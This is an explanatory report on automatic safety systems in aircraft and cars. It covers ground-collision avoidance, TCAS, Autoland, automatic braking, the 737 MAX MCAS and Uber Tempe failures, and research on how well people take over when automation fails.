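| Mid-air collision | Advice to climb or descend, which the pilots follow by hand | An autopilot that follows the same advice |
| Hitting the car ahead | Forward collision warning | Automatic emergency braking |

These hazards usually arise because a person has lost track of the situation, not because an engine or a pipe has broken, so they are only indirect evidence about system failures. A fourth system lands an aircraft when its pilots cannot. It has handled one known emergency, which began with a fault in the aircraft.

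### Avoiding the ground

Pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, overloaded or unconscious. US Air Force F-16s crashed this way 34 times between 1992 and 2004, killing 24 people, according to DefenceTalk. The Air Force Research Laboratory worked with the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, on an automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto-GCAS) to prevent such crashes.

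According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the computer works out where the aircraft is, scans a stored map of the terrain ahead and reduces it to a profile of the highest points. It continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it started to pull up now. If that path would hit the profile, the computer flies the recovery and hands control back at a safe height.

A pilot can dive steeply at the ground without the automatic recovery system interfering, as long as pulling up would still work. By the time the system acts, almost no time is left, so nobody could approve or veto the recovery in advance. Inagaki's *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (2005) explains that the computer first gives a "pull-up" warning and does nothing more if the pilot pulls up hard. It takes over only if the pilot does not respond. The pilot can also override the system.

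In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 flights without a failure, according to the Air Force's Air Combat Command. That is about 16 recoveries per flight, so the test pilots must have been triggering them deliberately. Even with that record, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 560, and real emergencies may be harder than planned ones. By 2016 more than 600 F-16s had the system and it had saved four pilots. Lockheed Martin later counted 10 pilots and 9 aircraft saved, in figures reproduced by Defence Blog.

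Most of these saves are probably real, because the system waits until a recovery is barely possible, and a pilot who has done nothing by then would very likely have crashed. But a count of saves includes only successes, so calculating a miss rate also requires the number of equipped aircraft that crashed into the ground anyway. Calculating a false alarm rate requires the number of recoveries that pilots did not want. The tests don't provide that number, because a recovery can work perfectly and still be unnecessary.

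Comparing F-16s with and without the system would help, but the two groups differ in other ways. The older F-16s had analogue flight controls that could not run the software, and many of them belonged to Guard and reserve units, which may fly different missions.

Airliners have a warning system instead. It compares the aircraft's position and height with a worldwide terrain database to calculate the clearance ahead. If there is too little, it sounds a caution and later a warning, but leaves the climb to the pilots. They have 20 to 30 seconds after the warning, which should be enough for a trained crew.

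The Cali crash shows that a crew's response to a warning can fail even when it is immediate. The crew pulled up at once but left the speed brakes out. They had an older version of the warning, and they had to get every step right in a hurry, in a situation they had already misunderstood. An automatic recovery doesn't depend on the crew's understanding, but it does need an accurate map and position.

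Auto-GCAS can also wait longer before it acts than a warning can before it sounds, which should reduce unnecessary activations.

### Collision advice between airliners

The airliner collision-avoidance system described earlier, which gives pilots five seconds to respond, is called TCAS. It can advise them to climb, descend or level off. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two computers coordinate so that one crew is advised to climb and the other to descend.

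Two aircraft collided over southern Germany on 1 July 2002, killing 71 people, although both had the collision-avoidance system TCAS. The crew of a DHL cargo aircraft followed its advice. An air traffic controller told the crew of the other aircraft, a Russian-built charter airliner, to descend seconds before they received a TCAS instruction to climb, and they kept descending.

The aircraft still move apart if one crew follows its advice and the other does nothing, but the first crew's manoeuvre no longer helps if the other crew does the opposite of its own advice. Four months after the collision, EUROCONTROL's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2002), a safety letter from the European air traffic agency, told pilots to follow the advice and inform the controller as soon as possible.

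Pilots still often don't follow advice from TCAS, the collision-avoidance system. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used 12 months of radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace. They found 1,256 cases in which an aircraft received advice in more than nine million flight hours, or about one in 7,000 hours. At that rate, a pilot who flies 800 hours a year would receive it about once in nine years, so few pilots have much practice outside a simulator.

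The researchers measured each aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the advice. On a strict reading of the industry's guidance, crews followed the advice correctly in 38% of cases. This standard is harsh because a pilot who takes the permitted five seconds to react has only three left to change the vertical speed. That is barely enough from level flight, and not enough if the aircraft was climbing fast and the advice was to descend. A second method, used in the table, allowed for reaction time and normal acceleration and counted 55% of responses as correct.

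| Response after eight seconds | Advice to climb or descend (270 cases) | Advice to level off (759 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 31% | 63% |
| Right direction but too weak | 39% | 28% |
| No clear response | 23% | 4% |
| Opposite direction | 3% | Under 1% |
| Excessive | 3% | 5% |

Crews did worst when the advice was to climb or descend, which usually requires a bigger change of path. Giving them longer did not help much, and even 16 seconds after the advice, no more than a third of these responses were correct. Airline pilots did better overall than business jet pilots (59% correct against 40%).

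Incorrect responses seem to have reduced the distance between aircraft. In close encounters, aircraft passed an average of 625 feet above or below each other when crews followed advice to climb, and 297 feet when crews did not respond. For advice to descend, the figures were 393 and 250 feet. However, only seven crews in these encounters followed the advice. In one encounter where the crew did not respond, the aircraft passed within 24 feet vertically and less than a nautical mile horizontally.

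Radar recordings also update only every four seconds, so the timing of each response is uncertain, and they don't show why a crew did not comply. Some crews may have seen the other aircraft and judged the manoeuvre unnecessary. Fortune (2015) reported an earlier EUROCONTROL study that found a lower share of wrong responses, about 25%, rising to 36% when the system changed or repeated its advice. The figure depends on how researchers score a response.

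None of the cases in that earlier study led to an accident, and most advice is given to aircraft that would not have collided anyway. But ignoring it can remove the last protection against a collision. A separate EUROCONTROL review of 90 cases in which aircraft came too close together found that crews had failed to follow the advice in two of the seven most serious.

### Letting the autopilot follow the advice

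Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* describes a function that lets the autopilot, rather than the pilots, fly the manoeuvres that TCAS advises. An early alert about nearby traffic arms a special autopilot mode. If TCAS then advises a manoeuvre, the autopilot aims for a vertical speed just inside the recommended range, so that the aircraft manoeuvres no more than necessary. The pilots can take over at any time, or fly the manoeuvre by hand with guidance on their displays.

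The function is close to level 6.5 on the automation scale. If the crew hesitates, the aircraft follows the advice, whereas without the function it would continue along the dangerous path.

Airbus analysed more than 130,000 flights of its A350 and A380 aircraft and found that crews kept the autopilot on in 91% of the cases in which TCAS gave advice. This shows that pilots accept the function, but it doesn't measure whether aircraft passed further apart as a result. The 91% can't fairly be compared with the 55%, because leaving an autopilot on is different from flying a manoeuvre accurately. Airbus also has an interest in airlines activating the function.

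The function has been standard on new A330s since 2012 and on new A320-family aircraft since 2017. But at the time of the article, it was active on only slightly more than 30% of the A320 and A330 aircraft in service, although some of the others had all the equipment needed for it.

Airbus has also tried to reduce unnecessary advice. TCAS projects an aircraft's current climb or descent and does not take into account that the crew is about to level off, so it may predict a collision with an aircraft at the next height. A second function slows the climb or descent earlier if there is traffic nearby, which can prevent the advice and may also weaken any cry-wolf effect.

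Neither function helps if TCAS is off. In a two-week sample of about 122,000 airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found that 1.4% had no working TCAS and another 0.6% had it in a mode that gives no advice on manoeuvres.

### The first automatic emergency landing

Garmin's Autoland can fly an aircraft to an airport and land it without a pilot. On 20 December 2025 it did so in an emergency for the first time, six years after Garmin introduced it. The aircraft was a Beechcraft King Air B200, a small twin-engine turboprop, which had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers.

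*King Air lands itself at KBJC* (General Aviation News, 2025) describes an aircraft that had what its owner, Buffalo River Aviation, called "a rapid, uncommanded loss of pressurization" at 23,000 feet. At that altitude, a person without oxygen can think clearly for only a few minutes. The pilots put on oxygen masks. Autoland then activated by itself, flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and landed it. Nobody needed medical treatment.

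The first official statements left it unclear whether the pilots had been conscious. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system* (2025) quotes the FAA, which said only that the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control and that the landing system had been activated. Garmin's statement, given in Thurber's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025), confirmed the activation and the landing and promised details later. The system's automated messages had reported that the pilots were incapacitated, but the owner's account in AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* made clear that they were not, and that they left the system on as a "conservative judgment". According to FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real-World Test*, they were confused at first, then watched it fly because conditions were complex.

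So the system responded to a real failure but was wrong about the state of the pilots. The expected-value calculation suggests this is a reasonable mistake to allow. Failing to act when both pilots are unconscious would probably kill everyone on board. An unneeded activation does much less harm because awake pilots can switch the system off, although controllers still have to clear other traffic out of the way.

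The landing is good evidence that Autoland can work outside a test, but much weaker evidence that it saves lives, because two conscious pilots with oxygen could probably have landed the aircraft themselves. One success in one attempt could also come from a system that fails most of the time, so confidence in Autoland's reliability has to come mainly from its certification tests.

### Automatic braking in cars

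There is far more data on automatic emergency braking than on any of the aircraft systems. The driver or the car has a few seconds at most to respond. A forward collision warning leaves the braking to the driver, while a car with automatic braking also brakes if the driver does not.

The main American figures come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, a group made up of the US road safety regulator (NHTSA) and several carmakers. Its 2022 study compared equipment data with 12 million police-reported crashes in 13 states. Autoblog's *Automatic emergency braking prevents rear-end crashes* (2022) gives the results relative to cars with neither system.

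| | Fewer rear-end crashes | Fewer rear-end crashes with injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 16% | 19% |
| Warning and automatic braking | 49% | 53% |

Cars that could brake by themselves therefore had about 39% fewer rear-end crashes than cars that could only warn. This fits Inagaki and Sheridan's point that a warning works only if the driver responds in time. If both systems recognised danger equally well, and automatic braking always prevented the crash when it detected danger, these figures would imply that drivers responded in time to about a third of the warnings given when a crash would otherwise have happened. This estimate is rough, because the two groups of cars differed in other ways and automatic braking sometimes starts too late to prevent a crash.

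A 2025 follow-up covered 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes. Automatic braking was associated with 46% fewer rear-end crashes among 2015–2017 models and 52% fewer among 2021–2023 models, according to Automotive Dive's *AEB tech has led to fewer rear-end crashes*. A later analysis by MITRE, the non-profit that runs the partnership, found up to 60% fewer rear-end crashes with injuries, and the reduction was again largest in the newest models.

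The effect is much smaller in insurance data. The Highway Loss Data Institute found 13% fewer property damage claims for cars whose only safety feature was automatic braking, as Axios reported in *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026). The two results don't necessarily conflict, because property damage claims also cover many crashes that automatic braking isn't designed to prevent. If about a quarter of claims came from rear-end crashes and braking halved those, total claims would fall by about 13%.

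### What comparisons without random assignment cannot show

Nobody assigned these cars to drivers at random, so drivers with automatic braking may differ from drivers without it. *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk*, a study of braking systems that detect pedestrians, dealt with this in two common ways. One was to compare the crash rates of cars with and without the system, using only models that offered it as an optional extra. This removes differences between models, but buyers who pay extra for safety equipment may also drive more carefully.

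The other method, quasi-induced exposure, compares crashes that the system could prevent with crashes that it should not affect. Suppose cars without the system have 100 rear-end crashes for every 100 crashes of an unrelated type, and cars with it have 50 for every 100. The estimated reduction is 50%. Drivers who drive less, or who are more careful in every way, have fewer crashes of both types, so the ratio hardly changes.

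The method fails if drivers differ in a way that affects only one type of crash. For example, people who buy automatic braking may be more likely to keep a long distance from the car ahead. The system must also have no effect on the supposedly unrelated type of crash. If researchers use crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind, and sudden automatic braking causes more of them, the system will look better than it is.

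Other problems affect both methods. Newer cars often have several safety features, so it's hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from any one of them. The improvement from 46% to 52% could come from better braking software or from something else about newer cars. Police reports leave out unreported crashes, and they may not show whether the driver had switched the system off.

These problems make the exact figures uncertain, but they probably don't explain the whole gap between warning and braking. If they did, something other than the braking itself would have to give drivers of cars with automatic braking almost 40% fewer rear-end crashes than drivers of cars with warnings, even after the study adjusted for the differences it could measure. The evidence that automatic braking works is stronger than the evidence on whether one version works better than another, or how much it would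 help a particular driver.

### Where automatic braking still falls short

A large average reduction can hide situations in which a system does badly. Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (November 2026) reported tests of four 2026 models by AAA, the American motoring association. The cars avoided collisions in the standard intersection scenarios, but three of the four failed to avoid some crashes when another vehicle turned into their path. Four cars are far too few to represent all those on the road, but the result shows that a car can pass a standard test and still fail in a slightly different situation.

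Nearly all new American vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds now have automatic braking because 20 manufacturers voluntarily promised to fit it. They met the last part of that promise in 2026, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). The current dispute is about how well the systems must work.

In May 2024 NHTSA issued a rule on automatic emergency braking that takes effect for most manufacturers in September 2029. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), cars must be able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, brake automatically at up to 90 mph when a collision with a vehicle is imminent, and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. NHTSA estimates that the rule would prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year. The carmakers' trade association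 challenged the rule in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since that February while the government reviews the rule.

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying its automatic emergency braking mandate by two years, to September 2031. The 2029 deadline stands unless the agency adopts the proposal, although the title of its press release, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the delay sound final. To justify the delay, NHTSA cited preliminary tests in which 2025 models could not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group quoted in Perez's *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (2026), called the delay unnecessary and said that it puts road users at further risk.

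If NHTSA's original estimate is right and today's systems provide none of the rule's benefit, a two-year delay would lead to at least 720 more deaths. The actual number would probably be much lower, because cars already have automatic braking, manufacturers keep improving it, and a new rule affects only new cars at first. NHTSA has asked for data on unnecessary braking, which a stricter standard could make more common.

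## What happens when an automatic response is triggered by mistake, or held back to avoid one?

When Autoland took over from two pilots who were still conscious, the mistake did little harm because they could have switched it off. Designers who give a machine authority to act often count on a person to step in if it is wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after an automatic system acted on a false reading and the crews did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

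### One faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and farther forward. According to the FAA (2020), this made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow in a few unusual situations, such as close to a stall. In a stall, the wings lose lift because the angle at which they meet the air, called the angle of attack, is too steep. To correct the control feel, Boeing added MCAS, software that pushes the nose down when the angle of attack gets too high by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

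The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from only one could activate MCAS. The pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with electric trim switches on the control wheel. But if the reading stayed high, MCAS acted again five seconds after they released the switches.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator NTSB, describes the crash of Lion Air Flight 610 from Jakarta. The left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20° higher than the right because a repairer had miscalibrated it. During takeoff the captain's control column began to shake, a stall warning, and the speed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. When the crew retracted the flaps, the automatic system MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew corrected this, and about five seconds later MCAS did it again. Later in the flight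 it did so more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew did not fully correct the last few movements, and the aircraft crashed into the sea.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight and landed safely. The captain used two cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. The crew took three minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem and stop MCAS, according to ThePrint.

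On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, the left sensor read about 59° higher than the right. The captain only partly corrected the first nose-down movement. After the second, the crew appear to have used the cutout switches, as the FAA had told pilots to four months earlier. This stopped MCAS but did not undo the nose-down trim it had already applied. It also disconnected the pilots' electric trim, so they could move the stabiliser only by hand, and they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. Two brief electric trim inputs about 32 seconds before impact suggest that the switches were back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* adds that the engines stayed at takeoff thrust and that the crew eventually could not overcome MCAS.

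### What Boeing assumed about the pilots

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't, and rated this hazard "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating relied on pilots noticing the stabiliser's movement, correcting it promptly and following the existing runaway stabiliser procedure if it continued. ThePrint reports that Boeing allowed one second to recognise the failure and three more to react. On the Lion Air accident flight, the crew took up to eight seconds just to use the trim switches, which were only a partial remedy.

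The rating mattered because it determined how reliable the system had to be. Under American guidance at the time, no single failure was supposed to cause a catastrophe. Boeing in effect relied on pilots to react quickly instead of adding a second sensor, and it could hardly have justified using only one if it had rated a false activation as catastrophic.

Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but simulated only the stabiliser's movement. A real sensor failure also shook the control column and set off speed and altitude alerts. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once could affect pilots. The one message that would have pointed to the sensors, "AOA DISAGREE", did not work unless the airline had chosen an optional display.

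Boeing also judged that repeated false activations were no worse than one, because it assumed that the crew would fully correct each of them. Satcom Guru's *flawed assumptions pave path to disaster* (2019) quotes this finding from an international review of the aircraft's certification. The judgment is doubtful even for very good pilots. A crew with an independent 95% chance of fully correcting each activation would have about a 36% chance of correcting 20 in a row.

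The expected-value calculation gives another reason to doubt the design. According to Leeham News' *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX*, pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS. Failing to activate it when needed would therefore usually do little harm, while activating it wrongly could destroy the aircraft. Airliners also rarely fly at the steep angles MCAS is meant to correct. MCAS should therefore activate only on very strong evidence, and a high reading from one sensor is weak evidence.

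### Why the crew of Qantas Flight 72 could recover

Adding sensors doesn't solve the problem if the software combines their readings badly. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011) describes an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth in October 2008. One of the three units supplying the aircraft's angle-of-attack readings began sending brief, false values.

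The flight control computers compared all three readings and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those differed too much from the others, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well for a single false spike, but a second spike that was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended could get through. On this flight, the computers averaged a false reading of 50.6° with a true one of about 2.3°, got roughly 26°, and pushed the nose down.

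The captain pulled back at once, but the controls did not respond for about two seconds. The aircraft lost 690 feet in 23 seconds. The dive threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling and injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously. A second, milder dive followed less than three minutes later. The crew recovered both times, diverted to Learmonth and landed safely.

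Like the 737 MAX crews, the A330 pilots faced many alarms, including false stall and overspeed warnings that they could not silence. They had less power to intervene at first, because their controls could not stop the dive for about two seconds, whereas the 737 MAX crews could interrupt MCAS at any time. The main differences were that the A330's commands ended by themselves and that the aircraft was at 37,000 feet. The crew did not have to work out the cause to regain control.

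Part of this protection was deliberate. Two functions had combined to push the nose down. Below 500 feet, the first acted only if a high reading lasted two seconds. The computers rejected a faulty unit after one second, so the spikes could not trigger it. The second worked only at high speed with the flaps retracted, so it could not act during the final approach. When Airbus simulated the first function just above 500 feet, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet even if the pilots did nothing.

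The flaw caused a dive on only one flight in more than 28 million flight hours. The certification rules allowed a failure that could seriously injure a few people to occur up to about once in 10 million hours, and a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion hours. The ATSB therefore found the flaw was within the permitted rate, despite the number of injuries. Airbus redesigned the software anyway.

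### Holding back the brakes in Tempe

Unnecessary braking can cause rear-end collisions, but holding back the brakes to avoid it can cause the opposite error.

Uber held back automatic braking in its self-driving test cars to avoid braking by mistake, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The concern was understandable, because the cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in self-driving mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle had rear-ended the test car. The report doesn't state how many followed unnecessary braking.

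When Uber's software detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. It did not alert the operator during that second. The car then braked if it could still avoid a crash within the software's braking limits. If it could not, it sounded an alert and slowed only gently.

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

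| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The car, travelling at 44 mph, detects her |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | The software classifies her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, discarding her earlier positions at each change |
| 1.2 seconds | The software predicts a collision and holds back braking |
| 0.2 seconds | The second ends, and the car sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown |
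| 0.02 seconds | The operator begins to steer |
| Impact | The car hits her at 39 mph |

The operator had been looking down, where she had put her phone, and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB gave her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash, and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid it or reduce its severity. Sounding the alert at the start of the one-second delay would have made little difference for an operator who was not already watching. In the experiment with student drivers described earlier, drivers took an average of 1.29 seconds to start braking after a correct alert, more than the 1.2 seconds that would have been left.

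Braking immediately might have made the crash less severe. If the car had started braking at its maximum of 7 metres per second squared when it predicted the collision, it would have hit her at roughly 18 mph, or 27 mph if the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to work. But Uber had also limited how quickly the braking force could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking and could not have done so before the impact even without the delay.

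The software's bigger error came earlier, because it was not designed to account for pedestrians away from crossings. In Uber's simulation, a later version started braking more than four seconds before the point of impact and avoided the crash.

Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking while its own software was driving. The two sets of radar could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo, which made the car, simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements and found that its system would have avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

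Under the earlier threshold rule, if an unnecessary emergency stop is a hundredth as bad as hitting a pedestrian, the car should brake whenever the chance of a real hazard is above about 1%. By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car had no time left to wait for better evidence.

After the crash, Uber removed the delay, let the car brake hard even when it could not avoid a collision, and kept Volvo's systems switched on. Uber reported no increase in unnecessary hard braking. However, it was then testing at up to 25 mph, down from 45 mph, so the result doesn't show how the changes would work at higher speeds.

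### Reducing the harm from wrong actions

The three cases differ in ways that help explain how much harm the automatic systems did.

| | 737 MAX | Qantas Flight 72 | Tempe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system did wrong | Pushed the nose down repeatedly | Pushed the nose down twice, briefly | Held back the brakes |
| Checks on the evidence | None between the two sensors | Three units compared, with a flaw | Several types of sensor, but the software discarded past positions |
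| Could a person stop or correct it? | Yes, if the crew understood the problem | Not for about two seconds | Yes, if already watching the road |
| Could they recover in time? | Yes at first, but with more difficulty later | Yes, with plenty of height | Probably not once the software predicted a collision |

The simplest remedy is to compare sensors. The revised 737 MAX software prevents MCAS from acting when the two angle-of-attack sensors differ by more than 5.5°. They differed by about 20° in one accident and 59° in the other, so MCAS would not have acted in either.

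Comparing sensors has a drawback. For example, suppose each sensor reads falsely high on 1 flight in 100,000, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | False activation | One faulty sensor disables the function |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 flight in 100,000 | Not applicable |
| Two sensors that must agree | 1 flight in 10 billion | 1 flight in 50,000 |
| Three sensors, majority decides | 3 flights in 10 billion | Never |

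Disagreement between two sensors shows that something is wrong but not which reading to believe, so the safe response is to switch the function off. That is acceptable for MCAS because pilots can fly without it, but less acceptable for the A330, whose flight controls need accurate angle-of-attack data to work properly. A third sensor keeps the function available after one failure, but does not reduce false activations any further than requiring two sensors to agree. According to Leeham News' *Pontifications*, the European regulator said it would probably require a third reading on the 737 MAX, from a "synthetic" sensor.

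The figures are also too optimistic if one cause, such as the same repair error, can affect several sensors. A flaw in the software that combines the readings can make all of them ineffective at once. The A330 had several flight control computers as well as three data units. A different computer was in control by the second dive, but it made the same error because it processed the readings in the same way.

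Another remedy is to limit what the system can do when it is wrong. MCAS can now act only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and it must stop while the pilots can still control the aircraft with the column alone. This means less help in a real emergency, because if one activation is not enough, MCAS will not act again until the angle has come back down. The A330's automatic system also lost some of its authority after the second dive, when computer faults switched the aircraft to a mode without one of the functions that had pushed the nose down. This made another dive less likely but also removed a protection against a real stall.

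The FAA also required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure after a stabiliser failure. Boeing added a monitor that compares the two flight control computers and stops wrong stabiliser commands, which protects against some computer faults as well as sensor faults. Fixing the aircraft after it had entered service was slow. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX for 20 months and spent more than 60,000 hours reviewing the changes.

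## How well do people take over when the automation fails?

Boeing's safety case for the 737 MAX relied on pilots to recognise a wrong command from MCAS and correct it within about four seconds. Many other designs also have the machine do the routine work and a person take over when it can't. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in 1983 why this is so hard for people.

### The ironies of automation

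Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote mainly about industrial process plants. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate as much of their work as they can. Operators are left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. Operators also get less practice, because the machine now does the easy work on which people used to learn.

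An experienced operator changes a plant's output smoothly, with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine run the plant may control it like a novice. The expert also has to take over when something is probably wrong with the process and the job needs more skill than usual.

Watching the machine is hard too. The owners installed it because it does the job better than the operator, yet they ask the operator to judge whether it is doing the job properly. If it decides faster than a person can, and from more information, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

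Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. The autopilot hid a fault this way when the China Airlines 747 lost an engine. Her last irony is that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training.

All this was an argument from the research and industrial experience of the time, not an experiment. Later researchers have tested parts of it.

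### Why watching makes it harder to take over

People are poor at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cited experiments by Mackworth to argue that even a highly motivated person can visually monitor a display effectively for only about half an hour if little happens on it. An audible alarm helps, but somebody then has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

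People may struggle to take over partly because their minds wander. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reviews studies in which people spent 24% to 60% of their time thinking about something other than their task. In one experiment, Casner and Schooler had pilots fly simulated approaches and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about. When the automation did more and the pilots had nothing to do, they thought more about unrelated matters instead of planning ahead.

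Complacency is a different problem. In a 1993 experiment that Gouraud and colleagues describe, Parasuraman and colleagues had people without pilot training steer, manage fuel and watch for engine faults in a flight simulation. Participants caught over 70% of the faults when they watched the engines themselves, but far fewer when they were responsible for catching what an imperfect automatic system missed. There was no such drop when supervising the automation was their only task.

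Boredom alone can't explain that result, since the people with the least to do did better. The others seem to have moved their attention to the work that needed it, which is partly sensible. Checking a system takes time from other tasks, so even an ideal operator would check a system that rarely fails less often than one that fails frequently. A researcher can't call someone complacent without knowing how often that person should have checked, and a low detection rate doesn't show this.

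A person who has not been controlling a system also knows less about its current state. Endsley's widely used definition of situation awareness has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and predicting what will happen next. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over within seconds doesn't have time to do this.

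According to *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, drivers who did other tasks were less aware of the situation with either kind of automation than when driving by hand. A driver using adaptive cruise control still has to attend to the road, but one whose car also steers can look away for much longer. Findings on partly automated cars are less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* that some studies found many more glances away from the road while others did not.

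Pilots who fly with automation seem to keep their manual skills better than their mental ones. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft were rusty but had held up reasonably well. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without the navigation display and recognising instrument failures. Pilots who stayed mentally engaged while supervising the automation seemed to keep those skills better. The sample was small, but the results suggest that an hour of hand flying each month might not preserve the skills that fade fastest.

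### The lumberjack effect

If these problems grow as the machine does more, a highly automated system should work better on ordinary days but leave people worse off when it breaks down. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, from the idea that taller trees fall harder. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend their 2014 meta-analysis, the main evidence for the effect. It combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it ranked higher on a scale like Sheridan and Verplank's, or if it took over a later step, such as choosing a response instead of only diagnosing the fault.

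Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the team ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated a rank correlation, Kendall's tau. Tau is +1 if an outcome always rises with more automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if it tends neither to rise nor to fall.

| Outcome as automation increased | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
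| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

The averages fit the lumberjack effect, but awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. Tau measures how consistently one condition beats another, not by how much. A tau of −0.34 could describe a delay of half a second or half a minute, so a designer can't use it to calculate expected value.

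The damage looked much worse when the automation chose actions instead of only providing information. Among experiments that included both kinds of automation, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The suggested reason is that people who choose the actions themselves stay better informed. This may well be right, but only two of those experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the same Berlin group ran both.

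Even a real lumberjack effect would not necessarily count against more automation. Let *q* be the share of occasions on which the automation fails. More automation is worthwhile on average if

(1 − *q*) × gain on an ordinary occasion > *q* × extra loss when the automation fails

If the automation fails once in 1,000 occasions, the extra loss from a failure would have to be about 1,000 times the ordinary gain to justify automating less. That is plausible in an aircraft, where the gain may be a little saved effort and the loss may be a crash, but much less plausible in a system that sorts parcels.

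### A test with professional nuclear crews

Most participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, instead tested licensed operating crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. Eight crews worked through procedures on a computerised system that ranged in four steps from fully manual to highly automated.

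In each scenario, the crew began with a routine test of the plant's pressure relief valves, and one valve stuck open. The crew was supposed to close a second valve on the same line. Other faults followed, and the stuck valve made them worse because it could let the reactor lose coolant and cool too fast.

More automation did not make the crews worse at handling the failure or change their workload. Their awareness improved, the opposite of the lumberjack prediction. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that designers should be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work. This fits their 2018 view that complex technological systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree.

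Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test, because the valve had failed while the aid still worked. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the aid itself disappears or gives wrong advice. A working aid could easily help a crew deal with a broken valve, and a more automated one might help more.

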